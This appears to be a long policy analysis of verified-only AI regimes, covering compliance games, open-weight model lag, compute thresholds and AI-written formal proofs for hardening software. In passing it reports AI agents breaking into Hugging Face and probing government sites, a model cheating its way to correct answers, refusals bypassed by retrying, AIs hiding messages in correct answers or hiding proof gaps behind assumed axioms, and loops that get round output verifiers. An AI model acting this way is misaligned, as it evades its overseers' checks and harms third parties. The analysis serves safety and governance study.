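This could be a problem for a verified-only regime, because inspectors might reveal how close the race is. But the regime only needs to know whether each developer complies, and checking that need not reveal how capable the developer's AI is. Ammann points out that a developer could demonstrate some properties with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. For instance, a developer could prove that a computing cluster had stayed under an agreed limit without revealing what it had trained there.

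The model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which makes a regime of this kind look safer. Under this assumption, the other teams pose no risk once a careful team has won. If a fifth-place team's AI can still help someone make a pathogen, these figures understate the risk.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines two states that can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better, when a disaster would harm both. If hostility is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, it holds back unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the gap is small, the trailing state cuts corners in the hope of overtaking, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In a verified-only world, the state most tempted to defect would therefore be a capable rival slightly behind the leader. Using export controls to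 keep it there could make defection more likely.

The same paper warns that making a technology safer can increase the danger. Suppose a state has a weak version of a system with a 5 per cent chance of disaster and a powerful version with a 20 per cent chance. It uses the weak one because it considers 20 per cent too high. If researchers then reduce the risk of the powerful version to 12 per cent, the state may switch to it, raising the risk it takes from 5 to 12 per cent. A verifier that offers only moderate assurance could have this effect if it led governments to run systems they would otherwise leave switched off. A regime that required a much lower bound on the risk would avoid this problem.

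A leader might also offer a rival benefits for not racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies pacts in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose by breaking it. When the gains from winning the race are large, whether the pact can hold depends on how far ahead the leader is.

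### Repeated choices and last chances

Real developers repeatedly decide whether to comply, so they can punish each other for defecting. In the original prisoner's dilemma, suppose each developer complies until it catches the other defecting, and then defects forever. A developer that always complies gets 4 a year. One that defects gets 5 in the first year and, if its rival notices at once, 2 a year after that. Complying is better if δ, the value today of a payoff of 1 next year, is at least 1/3, which most companies and governments would meet easily.

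Slower detection raises the minimum δ. If the rival notices a violation with probability q each year and complies until then, δ must be at least 1/(1 + 2q), which is about 0.38 when q = 0.8. If inspectors are equally skilled but visit only one developer in ten each year, q falls to 0.08 and δ must be at least 0.86.

*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) proposes a more elaborate repeated game, in which companies and states develop AI, share knowledge and submit to random audits that catch a defector 80 per cent of the time. Young argues that everyone can keep cooperating if verification is affordable, punishment hurts defectors, and shared knowledge is valuable enough to outweigh the benefits of secrecy and the fear of rivals' progress. Developers would register large training runs in advance and share their models with other members, and a member that broke the rules would lose access within 72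 hours.

Safety research plausibly gains value as more developers share it, which would raise the payoff from mutual compliance. The proof is weaker, because it is only a sketch and borrows a theorem for games in which everyone sees every defection, which contradicts the 80 per cent assumption. Two of the conditions also limit the weight that players can put on their rivals' progress. It must be low enough for sharing to be attractive and high enough for punishment to work, and Young offers no evidence that real developers fall between those limits.

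All such results depend on there being a next round. If the first developer to build a superintelligent system could disable its rivals, they could not punish it, and δ would be close to zero. Askell and colleagues similarly think that very rapid progress would make safety more like a single choice than a repeated one.

This is also when a cautious developer has the strongest reason to defect. Its own system may cause a catastrophe if it launches too early, but a less careful developer may launch first if it waits too long. Suppose its system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if launched now and a 2 per cent chance after a year of verification. During that year, a rival may launch a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing one. If the outcome depends only on which system launches first, launching now is safer whenever the rival has more than about a 29 per cent chance of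 launching that year.

But if the rival would launch anyway, launching early only adds a second danger, and the developer should wait. The excuse that someone worse would do it therefore holds only for a developer whose system could stop the others. Developers may also be too ready to believe that their own system is safer. If two developers reason this way about each other, both will launch without verification, although each would have preferred to wait.

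### How large is the safety tax?

Even a small tax on compliance can matter when payoffs are close. Suppose the tax lowers each complier's payoff by 0.5 in the hardened game, where the threshold was 1/3. Mutual compliance is then worth 3.5 and lone compliance 1, so the threshold returns to 2/3 and the whole benefit of hardening is lost. With a tax of 1, complying is never better than defecting.

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing tool, said that replacing AI with verified conventional software would be uncompetitive, because such software will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Society could use verified software where it is better, but some tasks would still need unverified software. He also did not think that verifying the AI models themselves was an option, because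 even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for today's formal tools to verify usefully.

These objections apply most directly to the plan of Tegmark and Omohundro, who want to rewrite what AI has learned as proof-carrying code. Dalrymple and colleagues would keep the AI as a neural network and verify its proposals. It would keep its skill at finding solutions but could not act on any that the verifier cannot approve. How much usefulness it would lose depends on the task. An AI that schedules power stations might lose almost none, while a research assistant might lose most of it.

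Stricter guarantees make an AI less useful. Ammann considers the danger that a clever AI could hide harmful messages in correct answers. One remedy is to require a proof that an answer is the only correct one, so the AI can only give that answer or decline. That works for a problem with a single solution, but there are many acceptable ways to write a computer program or design a drug. Ammann suggests relaxing the rule by limiting how much information the AI's choice of answer can carry, which would recover some usefulness but weaken the guarantee.

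Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry about verification's cost by comparing it with the cost of testing. A developer that relies on thorough tests has to pay for them again with every new system, which tempts it to skip some. Safety specifications and verification methods are expensive to create but reusable. Suppose that a world model, a specification and a verifier for one industry together cost 100 to build, and that each new AI system then costs 1 to verify or 5 to test. The total costs are equal at 25 systems, and verification is cheaper beyond that.

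This is a good reply to the complaint that verification is expensive, provided that developers share the initial cost or produce many systems for the same field. Developers cannot use a model of the power grid to certify an AI that designs drugs, so each field needs its own investment. The reply does not answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because spreading the cost of a verifier over many systems does not restore the capability each system lost. A defector that can use AI for every task, including tasks nobody knows how to specify, would keep that advantage even if verification were free.

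Defecting might also take very little effort. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a user can turn a tool that only gives advice into an agent by writing a short loop of code that queries it for the best next action, carries out that action automatically and repeats. A company licensed to use the tool could therefore break the rules without building a new AI system.

### Whether certificates can create trust

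Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the regime could hold because a certificate lets parties who distrust each other check that a system meets an agreed specification. They compare this to nuclear treaties, which states could ratify partly because each could verify that the others were not diverting nuclear activities to military purposes. In the two-developer game, a certificate would raise p.

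It would do so only if the certificate belonged to the machine in question, which Dickson doubts. The wiring may differ from the design, or the manufacturer may have added a backdoor. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication in reply. In a typical version, a tamper-resistant chip holds a secret key that the chip's owner cannot extract. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the program it is running and signs it with the key, and an inspector compares the fingerprint with the one on the certificate.

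Such a scheme would catch a company that certified one program and loaded another onto the same chip. The inspector would still have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Two companies in one country might both accept a chip from a third company, but rival states might suspect each other's chips and would need some way to examine them jointly. Dickson is therefore right that mathematics alone cannot check a proof about a physical object, but Ammann never claimed that it could. Their dispute is about how good tamper-resistant hardware can become.

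Even perfect hardware could not rule out a second, undeclared system. Suppose a developer sees a 40 per cent chance that its rival has one. A valid certificate for the declared system does not change that estimate, because an honest rival and a cheating one would produce the same certificate. The developer's estimate of p, the probability that its rival complies, stays at 0.6, which is below the threshold of 2/3 in the unhardened game but above the threshold of 1/3 in the hardened one. Certificates work best combined with hardening, which lets a developer comply despite doubts that certificates cannot remove.

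### What companies did in 2026

No AI company has yet had to choose whether to leave a verified-only regime, but several have had to decide whether to slow down for safety while their rivals continued. In early 2025, Ammann said that the leading laboratories mostly hoped they would know better how to handle dangerous capabilities by the time these emerged, and that some had voluntarily committed to pause if they did not.

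Anthropic had made such a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models require. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the race model's prediction that, when everyone knows the standings, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead.

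Later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company suspended part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

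In a strict prisoner's dilemma, neither company would have stopped while others carried on, so the payoffs must have been different. The companies most likely expected to bear some of the harm themselves, through damaged reputations, lawsuits or new regulation. Askell and colleagues credit the same mechanism for safety in older industries. But both companies acted after incidents involving their own systems, and each decided for itself what to stop and for how long. A verified-only regime would require them to hold back before anything had gone wrong, until they had a proof.

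Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to change what rivals expected of one another. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, from the news agency ANI, reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this commitment and that Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. However, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need to slow down together, and that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model.

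Altman's promise is some evidence that one company's restraint can encourage another's, as it would in the game with a threshold. But a company gives up little by admitting evaluators, even if its rivals don't follow. It risks much larger losses by slowing down, and Amodei asked for coordination on that without committing Anthropic to act alone. Ten days after the essay appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and on 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's latest pause, Google announced a new frontier model.

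## How quickly unrestricted AI reaches defectors

Most potential defectors cannot build a frontier model, so how soon they become dangerous depends on when they can get someone else's or afford to build one. They can download an open-weight model, steal a closed one, train their own, or misuse a tool that the regime permits.

### Ways to get a model

Downloading a model is the easiest way for defectors to get unrestricted AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo that training. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a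 few times.

A verified-only regime would have to forbid developers from publishing capable models, because a downloaded copy runs without the verifier. The ban would keep these models from defectors only if every developer able to produce one complied. In 2024, Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro discussed the plan Omohundro had drawn up with Tegmark and noted that any group in the world can release weights over a file-sharing network. A company in a country outside the regime could supply everybody else, and nobody can recall the copies people already have.

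Defectors could steal a model before its developer releases it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is about a terabyte, which an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second can carry in less than a day. Running it takes a rack of expensive servers, so a state with data centres would get far more out of the theft than a small criminal group would.

Independent training takes the most resources, since the defector needs chips, data and skilled staff. Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, takes fewer but may leave gaps in the new model's abilities. In a joint British and American test, Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 fell far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, and the news site The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. Distillation would explain the result if the stronger models had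 refused to answer questions about attacks, leaving few such answers to train on. A verified-only regime gives defectors less to copy, because its systems release only approved outputs.

### A tool in a loop

A user can turn a tool the regime has approved into an agent by writing a short loop that carries out the tool's advice and asks for more. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls this a "trivial for-loop" and considers it the only general difference between tools and agents. A defector who does this gets the capability on the same day as compliant customers.

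A verifier that checks every output may not stop this, depending on its specification. Suppose the specification only forbids outputs that contain malicious software. A user could ask for a function that lists the files on a computer, then one that compresses them, then one that sends a file to a remote address. Each output passes, because backup programs do all of this too. The user's loop then combines the functions to steal data.

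Dalrymple and colleagues' definition is stricter, since their world model must include every future effect that bears on the specification. To meet it, a verifier would have to treat each piece of advice as an action that someone will carry out, and remember what it had already approved for the same user. It would then catch the theft if it knew that the files belonged to someone else. But the user could describe the victim's network as their own, or spread the requests over several accounts. A check at the point of action, such as in the robot or a bank's payment system, is harder to deceive in this way. It is also a form of hardening, and would work just as well against AI that no verifier had checked.

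Loops also weaken numerical guarantees. If each output has at most a one in a million chance of causing harm, a loop that makes 10,000 requests a day has at most a 1 per cent chance of causing harm each day. After a hundred days these limits add up to 100 per cent, so they no longer guarantee anything. The regime would need to set its limit per user or per year instead of per answer.

A defender of the plan argued in a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post that an AI which cannot prove its program safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another reader replied that this rule would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if applied to every potentially dangerous use. Both are probably right, because such a strict rule would stop most harmful loops but also rule out most general-purpose assistants.

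### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The lag of an open-weight model is the time since a closed model first scored as high. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. Scores for individual models have a large statistical uncertainty, and Kimi K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159.

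AISI's July 2026 evaluation covered only cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence, because it comes from fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

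Newer figures for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones include one in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and one in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which applied Epoch's method to cyber tests alone. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a lag of 5.7 months on cyberattacks. It measured the length of an attack by how long a human expert would need to complete it. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the length of attack that a model can complete half the time has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The best open-weight models could therefore manage attacks about half as long as the best closed ones could.

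| What the test measures | Source and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber | AISI, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Offensive cyber | Lyptus, in The Decoder, 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | about 7 months |
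| Cyber | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. The general lag grew by a month between Epoch's two estimates, while the cyber lag shrank on AISI's tests. None of the figures covers biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

AISI also declined to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber skill that closed models had made in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, like Mythos Preview, it can build complete attacks on software without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in presenting open-weight models as dangerous, but the underlying numbers are still striking. Kumari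 (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in a test on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to show that either model is better.

Barry's estimate of six or seven months is less alarming, because counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two results are compatible if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building exploits and weaker at other parts of an attack. Irregular, a security firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage scenarios, and it completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and that closed models had begun the same progression with GPT-5.2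 in December 2025.

In tests of GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws planted in open-source code, Irregular also found that code memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. This is a reason to distrust those scores, because a model that has memorised the original code can spot the change without much skill at finding flaws. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so it is unclear whether the effect makes the lag look shorter or longer than it is.

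Defectors with little hardware wait longer. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. These defectors can instead rent servers cheaply. AISI estimated that one full attempt on its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and $85 with the closed models it used for comparison.

All these lags come from a world in which several companies publish their best models within months of building them. If a regime stopped most of these companies from publishing, the wait could be much longer for hobbyists and criminals, but not for a state that trains its own models.

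### How a compute limit loosens

A regime might try to keep defectors from training dangerous models by limiting the computation they can use. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. The difficulty is that better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed for any given capability. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold reduction takes

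log 10 / log r years,

which is about 2.1 years if r is 3 and 1.3 years if r is 6. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and inspectors can reliably detect only training runs above 10^25. At the slower rate the capability slips under their threshold in just over two years. To keep up, they would have to lower the threshold 27-fold within three years, or 216-fold at the faster rate. Cheaper chips help defectors further. If a given budget also buys a third more computation each year, the cost of the capability falls fourfold a year, and a tenfold reduction takes about 1.7 years.

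Nobody knows r precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to fourteen months. That gives an r of 2.8 (range 1.8 to 5.3), so a tenfold reduction in the computation needed could take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the gain appears only at large scale and that progress for small models has been far slower. If so, a defector with few chips benefits less from better algorithms than the average suggests.

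The relationship between training compute and capability is even less regular among actual models. In Epoch's data, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 and scores 126 on the ECI, while the open-weight Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 and scores 148. A limit of 10^25, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would have covered GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 and Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 with nearly the same score, but Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about a hundred times as much compute to train. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have taken about ten times as much compute as the Qwen3 model.

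A limit on training also doesn't restrict what a user can gain by running a model for longer. When Lyptus let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex use two million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), it could complete attacks that would take an expert about 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens and no further training, it could complete attacks that would take an expert 10.5 hours.

### The adaptation window

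Even if unrestricted AI will eventually spread, the delay may be useful. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that as the computation needed for a given capability falls, more actors gain access to it (the access effect). But the same efficiency gains also let the actors with the most computation achieve more (the performance effect), so they tend to reach new capabilities first. They can then discover which capabilities are dangerous and help others prepare before those capabilities spread. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this interval an adaptation buffer and thinks governments should concentrate on using it well because they cannot stop the spread for long.

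The months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 were an adaptation window of this kind. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time. But attackers can still exploit a known flaw until someone writes a fix and users install it. If defenders need two months to find a flaw, one to fix it and five to update everyone's machines, the last users are protected after eight months. If attackers catch up after six, those users are exposed for two months.

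Publishing a fix can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the period between Mozilla publishing a fix for its Firefox browser and users receiving the update. They had GLM-5.3 work backwards from the published fixes to the flaws. The model built attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. These attacks let a malicious website read files on a visitor's computer. During those days or weeks, a faster update process would help defenders, but a long head start in finding flaws does not.

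It is hard to judge how well the window worked overall. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. Then came "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, since someone exploiting the Firefox flaw would still have to get people to visit the website. The disclosures are also ambiguous evidence, because defenders finding and reporting flaws would also produce a wave of them. And because they came after the head start, nobody can tell how much worse things would have been without that head start.

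### If compliant actors are not ahead

The argument for the window assumes that whoever reaches a dangerous capability first will warn the others. In a verified-only regime, compliant actors would have to get there first, even though they must verify their AI and defectors do not.

Suppose they begin six months ahead, but each new kind of system needs nine months of work on its world model and specification before the verifier can approve anything useful. Defectors would then be using the capability three months before compliant actors could, and the window would belong to the attackers. A lasting slowdown has the same effect more gradually. If compliance cuts the pace of progress to a fraction f of the defectors' pace, a lead of L months shrinks to

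L − (1 − f)t

after t months. A six-month lead lasts five years if f is 0.9, two years if it is 0.75, and one year if it is 0.5.

This treats defectors as independent, but many are not. People who download models, or distil them from stronger ones, depend on the leaders' progress and would slow down if the leaders did. They can catch up with the leaders but not overtake them. A rival state or company with its own chips and researchers can overtake them, and if it also publishes its models, everyone who relies on downloads moves ahead with it.

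One answer is to license a few organisations to run stronger, unverified systems for defence. They could look for dangerous capabilities and repair flaws while everyone else waited for proofs. This would restore the lead, but the world's most capable AI would then be unrestricted by design and a target for theft. Licensed systems could also escape or attack others, as OpenAI's systems did in July during what was meant to be a test. A rival government would also struggle to tell a licensed defence programme from a secret attempt to win the race.

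Ammann's idea of containing an untrusted system avoids some of this. The stronger AI might, for example, release a software repair only with a proof that the repair removes the flaw. Checking a repair is often much easier than finding one, so verification here might delay defenders only slightly. But defenders keep their lead only if the untrusted system stays isolated, and only in areas where people can write precise specifications, and attackers can target other areas.

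Governments could instead slow the defectors by monitoring chips and large training runs. That would considerably strengthen the case for universal compliance, because the defences would then be adequate only while enforcement worked.

Compliant actors could instead accept that their lead will run out and use it while it lasts. Goldhaber and Omohundro call a pause in AI development unstable, because other countries could speed up while the United States waited. A reader replied that even an unstable pause is useful because it provides more time. A regime that starts six months ahead could benefit in the same way if it uses those months to build defences that will still work against the next generation of unrestricted AI. Repairing one flaw at a time would not be enough, because the next generation will find others.

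## Hardening software and networks with verified code

Verified software could end the race between finding flaws and repairing them, at least for the programs it covers. It is also the main reply to the claim that the least restricted actor determines how safe everyone is. If attackers cannot break into the systems they need, the chance that an attempt succeeds, s, stays low no matter how many defectors there are.

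Goldhaber and Omohundro want AI to replace the world's flawed software with versions that come with proofs. In the hopeful scenario they described in 2024, people would give an AI model their existing code and documentation during 2025, the model would return replacements with proofs, and software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. This didn't happen in 2025, but their argument doesn't depend on the date.

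Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that an AI that finds bugs is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, since both can run it on the same code. A proof about a program covers every possible input, so even a better bug-finder can't find any of the bugs that the proof rules out. Ammann thinks this could plausibly let defenders "exit the cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely".

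Until then, attackers can use the same tools. Omohundro expects powerful AI to use formal models to search unproved systems for weaknesses, and a failed proof attempt often points to an input that breaks the program. Defenders gain an advantage only where they finish the proof and install the verified code.

### From a flawed program to a proved one

Defenders begin by choosing a component, ideally a small program on which many others rely, such as an operating system's kernel, which controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. They then have to work out what the component should do from its documentation, tests and old code. The old code is an unreliable guide because it contains bugs, but other programs may depend on its oddities. Ammann wants more work on AI that can infer intended behaviour from old code and tests.

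The next step is to write the specification. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give a small example, a function that reverses the digits of a whole number, so that 123 becomes 321. The computer stores the number in 32 bits, which leaves no room for anything above 2,147,483,647. Reversing 1,999,999,999 would give a larger number than that, so the specification has to cover this case too:

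for every whole number x from −2^31 to 2^31 − 1, reverse(x) = R(x),

where R(x) is x with its digits reversed and its sign kept, or 0 if the result does not fit.

An AI then writes the program, the proof or both. The program here repeatedly takes the last digit off the remaining number and adds it to the end of the result. Starting from 123, the remaining number and the result go from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true before every pass through the loop. In this case, the invariant is that appending the remaining digits to the result in reverse order gives R(x). This is true at the start, and each pass keeps it true, so when no digits remain, the result is R(x). Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant by itself and completed the proof, about 150 lines long, in about two minutes.

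A proof checker then verifies every step of the proof. It should also list the axioms, the facts the proof assumes, because an AI can hide a gap by assuming whatever it could not prove. Finally, the defenders have to install the new program everywhere the old one ran. If the proof covers only the source code, they also have to trust the compiler that turns it into machine instructions.

### Proofs before AI wrote them

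The best-known verified kernel is seL4, whose developers completed their first full proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. At that rate, only a few critical programs would be worth the effort.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested such a kernel in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small drone and an unmanned helicopter using seL4 and other verified components. A team of professional hackers received access to one part of the helicopter's computer system and had six weeks to reach the flight controls from there, but failed. The engineers had not verified everything on board, but the kernel isolated the compromised part from the rest.

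One team's failure over six weeks is weak evidence that an AI able to keep trying for years would also fail. The proof is a better reason for confidence than the trial, which mainly tested whether the proof's assumptions held on a real aircraft. Ammann cites seL4 and HACMS as evidence that formal methods can eliminate exploitable bugs, but accepts that the work was too labour-intensive to be widely adopted.

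### What AI can now prove

Tegmark reported in 2025 that AI could write verified code to a given specification in 82 per cent of cases in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding*, in which Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 specifications, most for a single function, and gave each one to ordinary commercial models. The models usually had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each failure. Dafny and Verus, the tool used for Rust, hand routine steps to automatic solvers, while Lean requires the AI to spell out more of the argument. The tasks also differed between languages, so the gaps between the percentages are not due to the languages alone.

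In May 2026, *VeriContest* (2026) reported much worse results on problems from programming competitions. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 98 per cent of the problems, but it produced an acceptable specification for only 57 per cent and an acceptable proof for 14 per cent. It managed all three for about 7 per cent of the problems.

Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007 problems in an extended version of the same collection. The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof. The two results are not directly comparable because GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof, in Verus, while Opus 5.5 worked in Lean and could revise a proof for three hours. The team also works for Asymptotic, the company that built the verifier. Even so, the result considerably weakens the claim that proofs are too expensive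 for ordinary small programs.

Whole programs are harder, because changing one function can invalidate proofs about others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, met 87 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects within the limit of 90 minutes each. The failures must have been concentrated in particular projects, because an agent with that success rate and randomly scattered failures would almost never have finished a project of average size (63 specifications). Ye and colleagues found that the unfinished projects tended to need a shared set of intermediate results that the agent never worked out.

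Newer models may already do better. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that several combinations of models and tools solved all 100 tasks in a sample from larger projects. However, one of those scores, from Claude Opus 5, fell to 89 under a stricter rule about which axioms a proof may use.

| Test | What the AI wrote | Best result |
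|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 | Code and proof, mostly single functions | 82% (Dafny), 44% (Rust), 27% (Lean) |
| *VeriContest*, May 2026 | Proof only, one attempt | 14% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, October 2026 | Proof only, with revisions | 100% |
| Ye and colleagues, August 2026 | Code and proof, whole projects | 27 of 43 |

The largest results come from people directing many agents for weeks. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified all of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, runs on several processors at once and includes a file system. The proof also covers power failures and applies to the exact file the machine loads, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

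The work took 102 days, which is less than seven person-months even if both men worked on nothing else. That is about one thirty-fifth of the effort that seL4 took, for a kernel not much smaller. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's contribution, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on tools that did not exist in 2009. They also remained heavily involved, and typed 160,000 words of instructions. The full development runs to 1.6 million lines, about 240 for each line of the kernel. That is more than a person could review, but a checker does it instead.

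According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, Google DeepMind researchers and their AI agents proved that the compiled encryption library of Signal, a widely used messaging app, meets its specification. The agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol and 5.3 million on the compiled code, and flagged 1 per cent of the codebase for people to check. The proof covers only the library, so attackers might still get in through the rest of the app or the phone's operating system.

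*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how Philipp, at the German security company secunet, directed agents that wrote 78,000 lines of security software, including encryption routines and the protocols that protect web and office connections. He spent about six hours supervising the work on one encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp puts the overall saving at 20 to 40 times, but he describes the comparison with the junior developer as illustrative only. For most of the software, the proofs rule out errors such as reading outside its allotted memory but do not show that it computes the right answer.

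Goldhaber and Omohundro predicted in July 2024 that within two years an AI might produce a verified program in an afternoon from a statement of the requirements. This was too cautious for single functions but too optimistic for a kernel, which took Kaashoek and Zeldovich months, much of that time spent working out the requirements.

### Discovery against repair

AI's ability to find flaws has improved at least as quickly. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview discovered thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, but users still have to install each fix.

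Suppose defenders find one serious flaw a month in a widely used program, publish a fix at once, and need five months to install it on every machine. At any time, the slowest users are exposed to about five flaws that attackers can learn about from the published fixes. If AI raises the rate of discovery to ten a month, that number rises to about fifty. Faster discovery makes these users less safe unless installation also speeds up or defenders eventually run out of flaws to find.

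A verified replacement would also take five months to reach everyone. But defenders would have to install it only once to remove a whole class of flaws, whereas they have to keep installing fixes for individual flaws. Verifying code also uncovers bugs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found eleven in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, even though xv6 is small and people have studied it for years.

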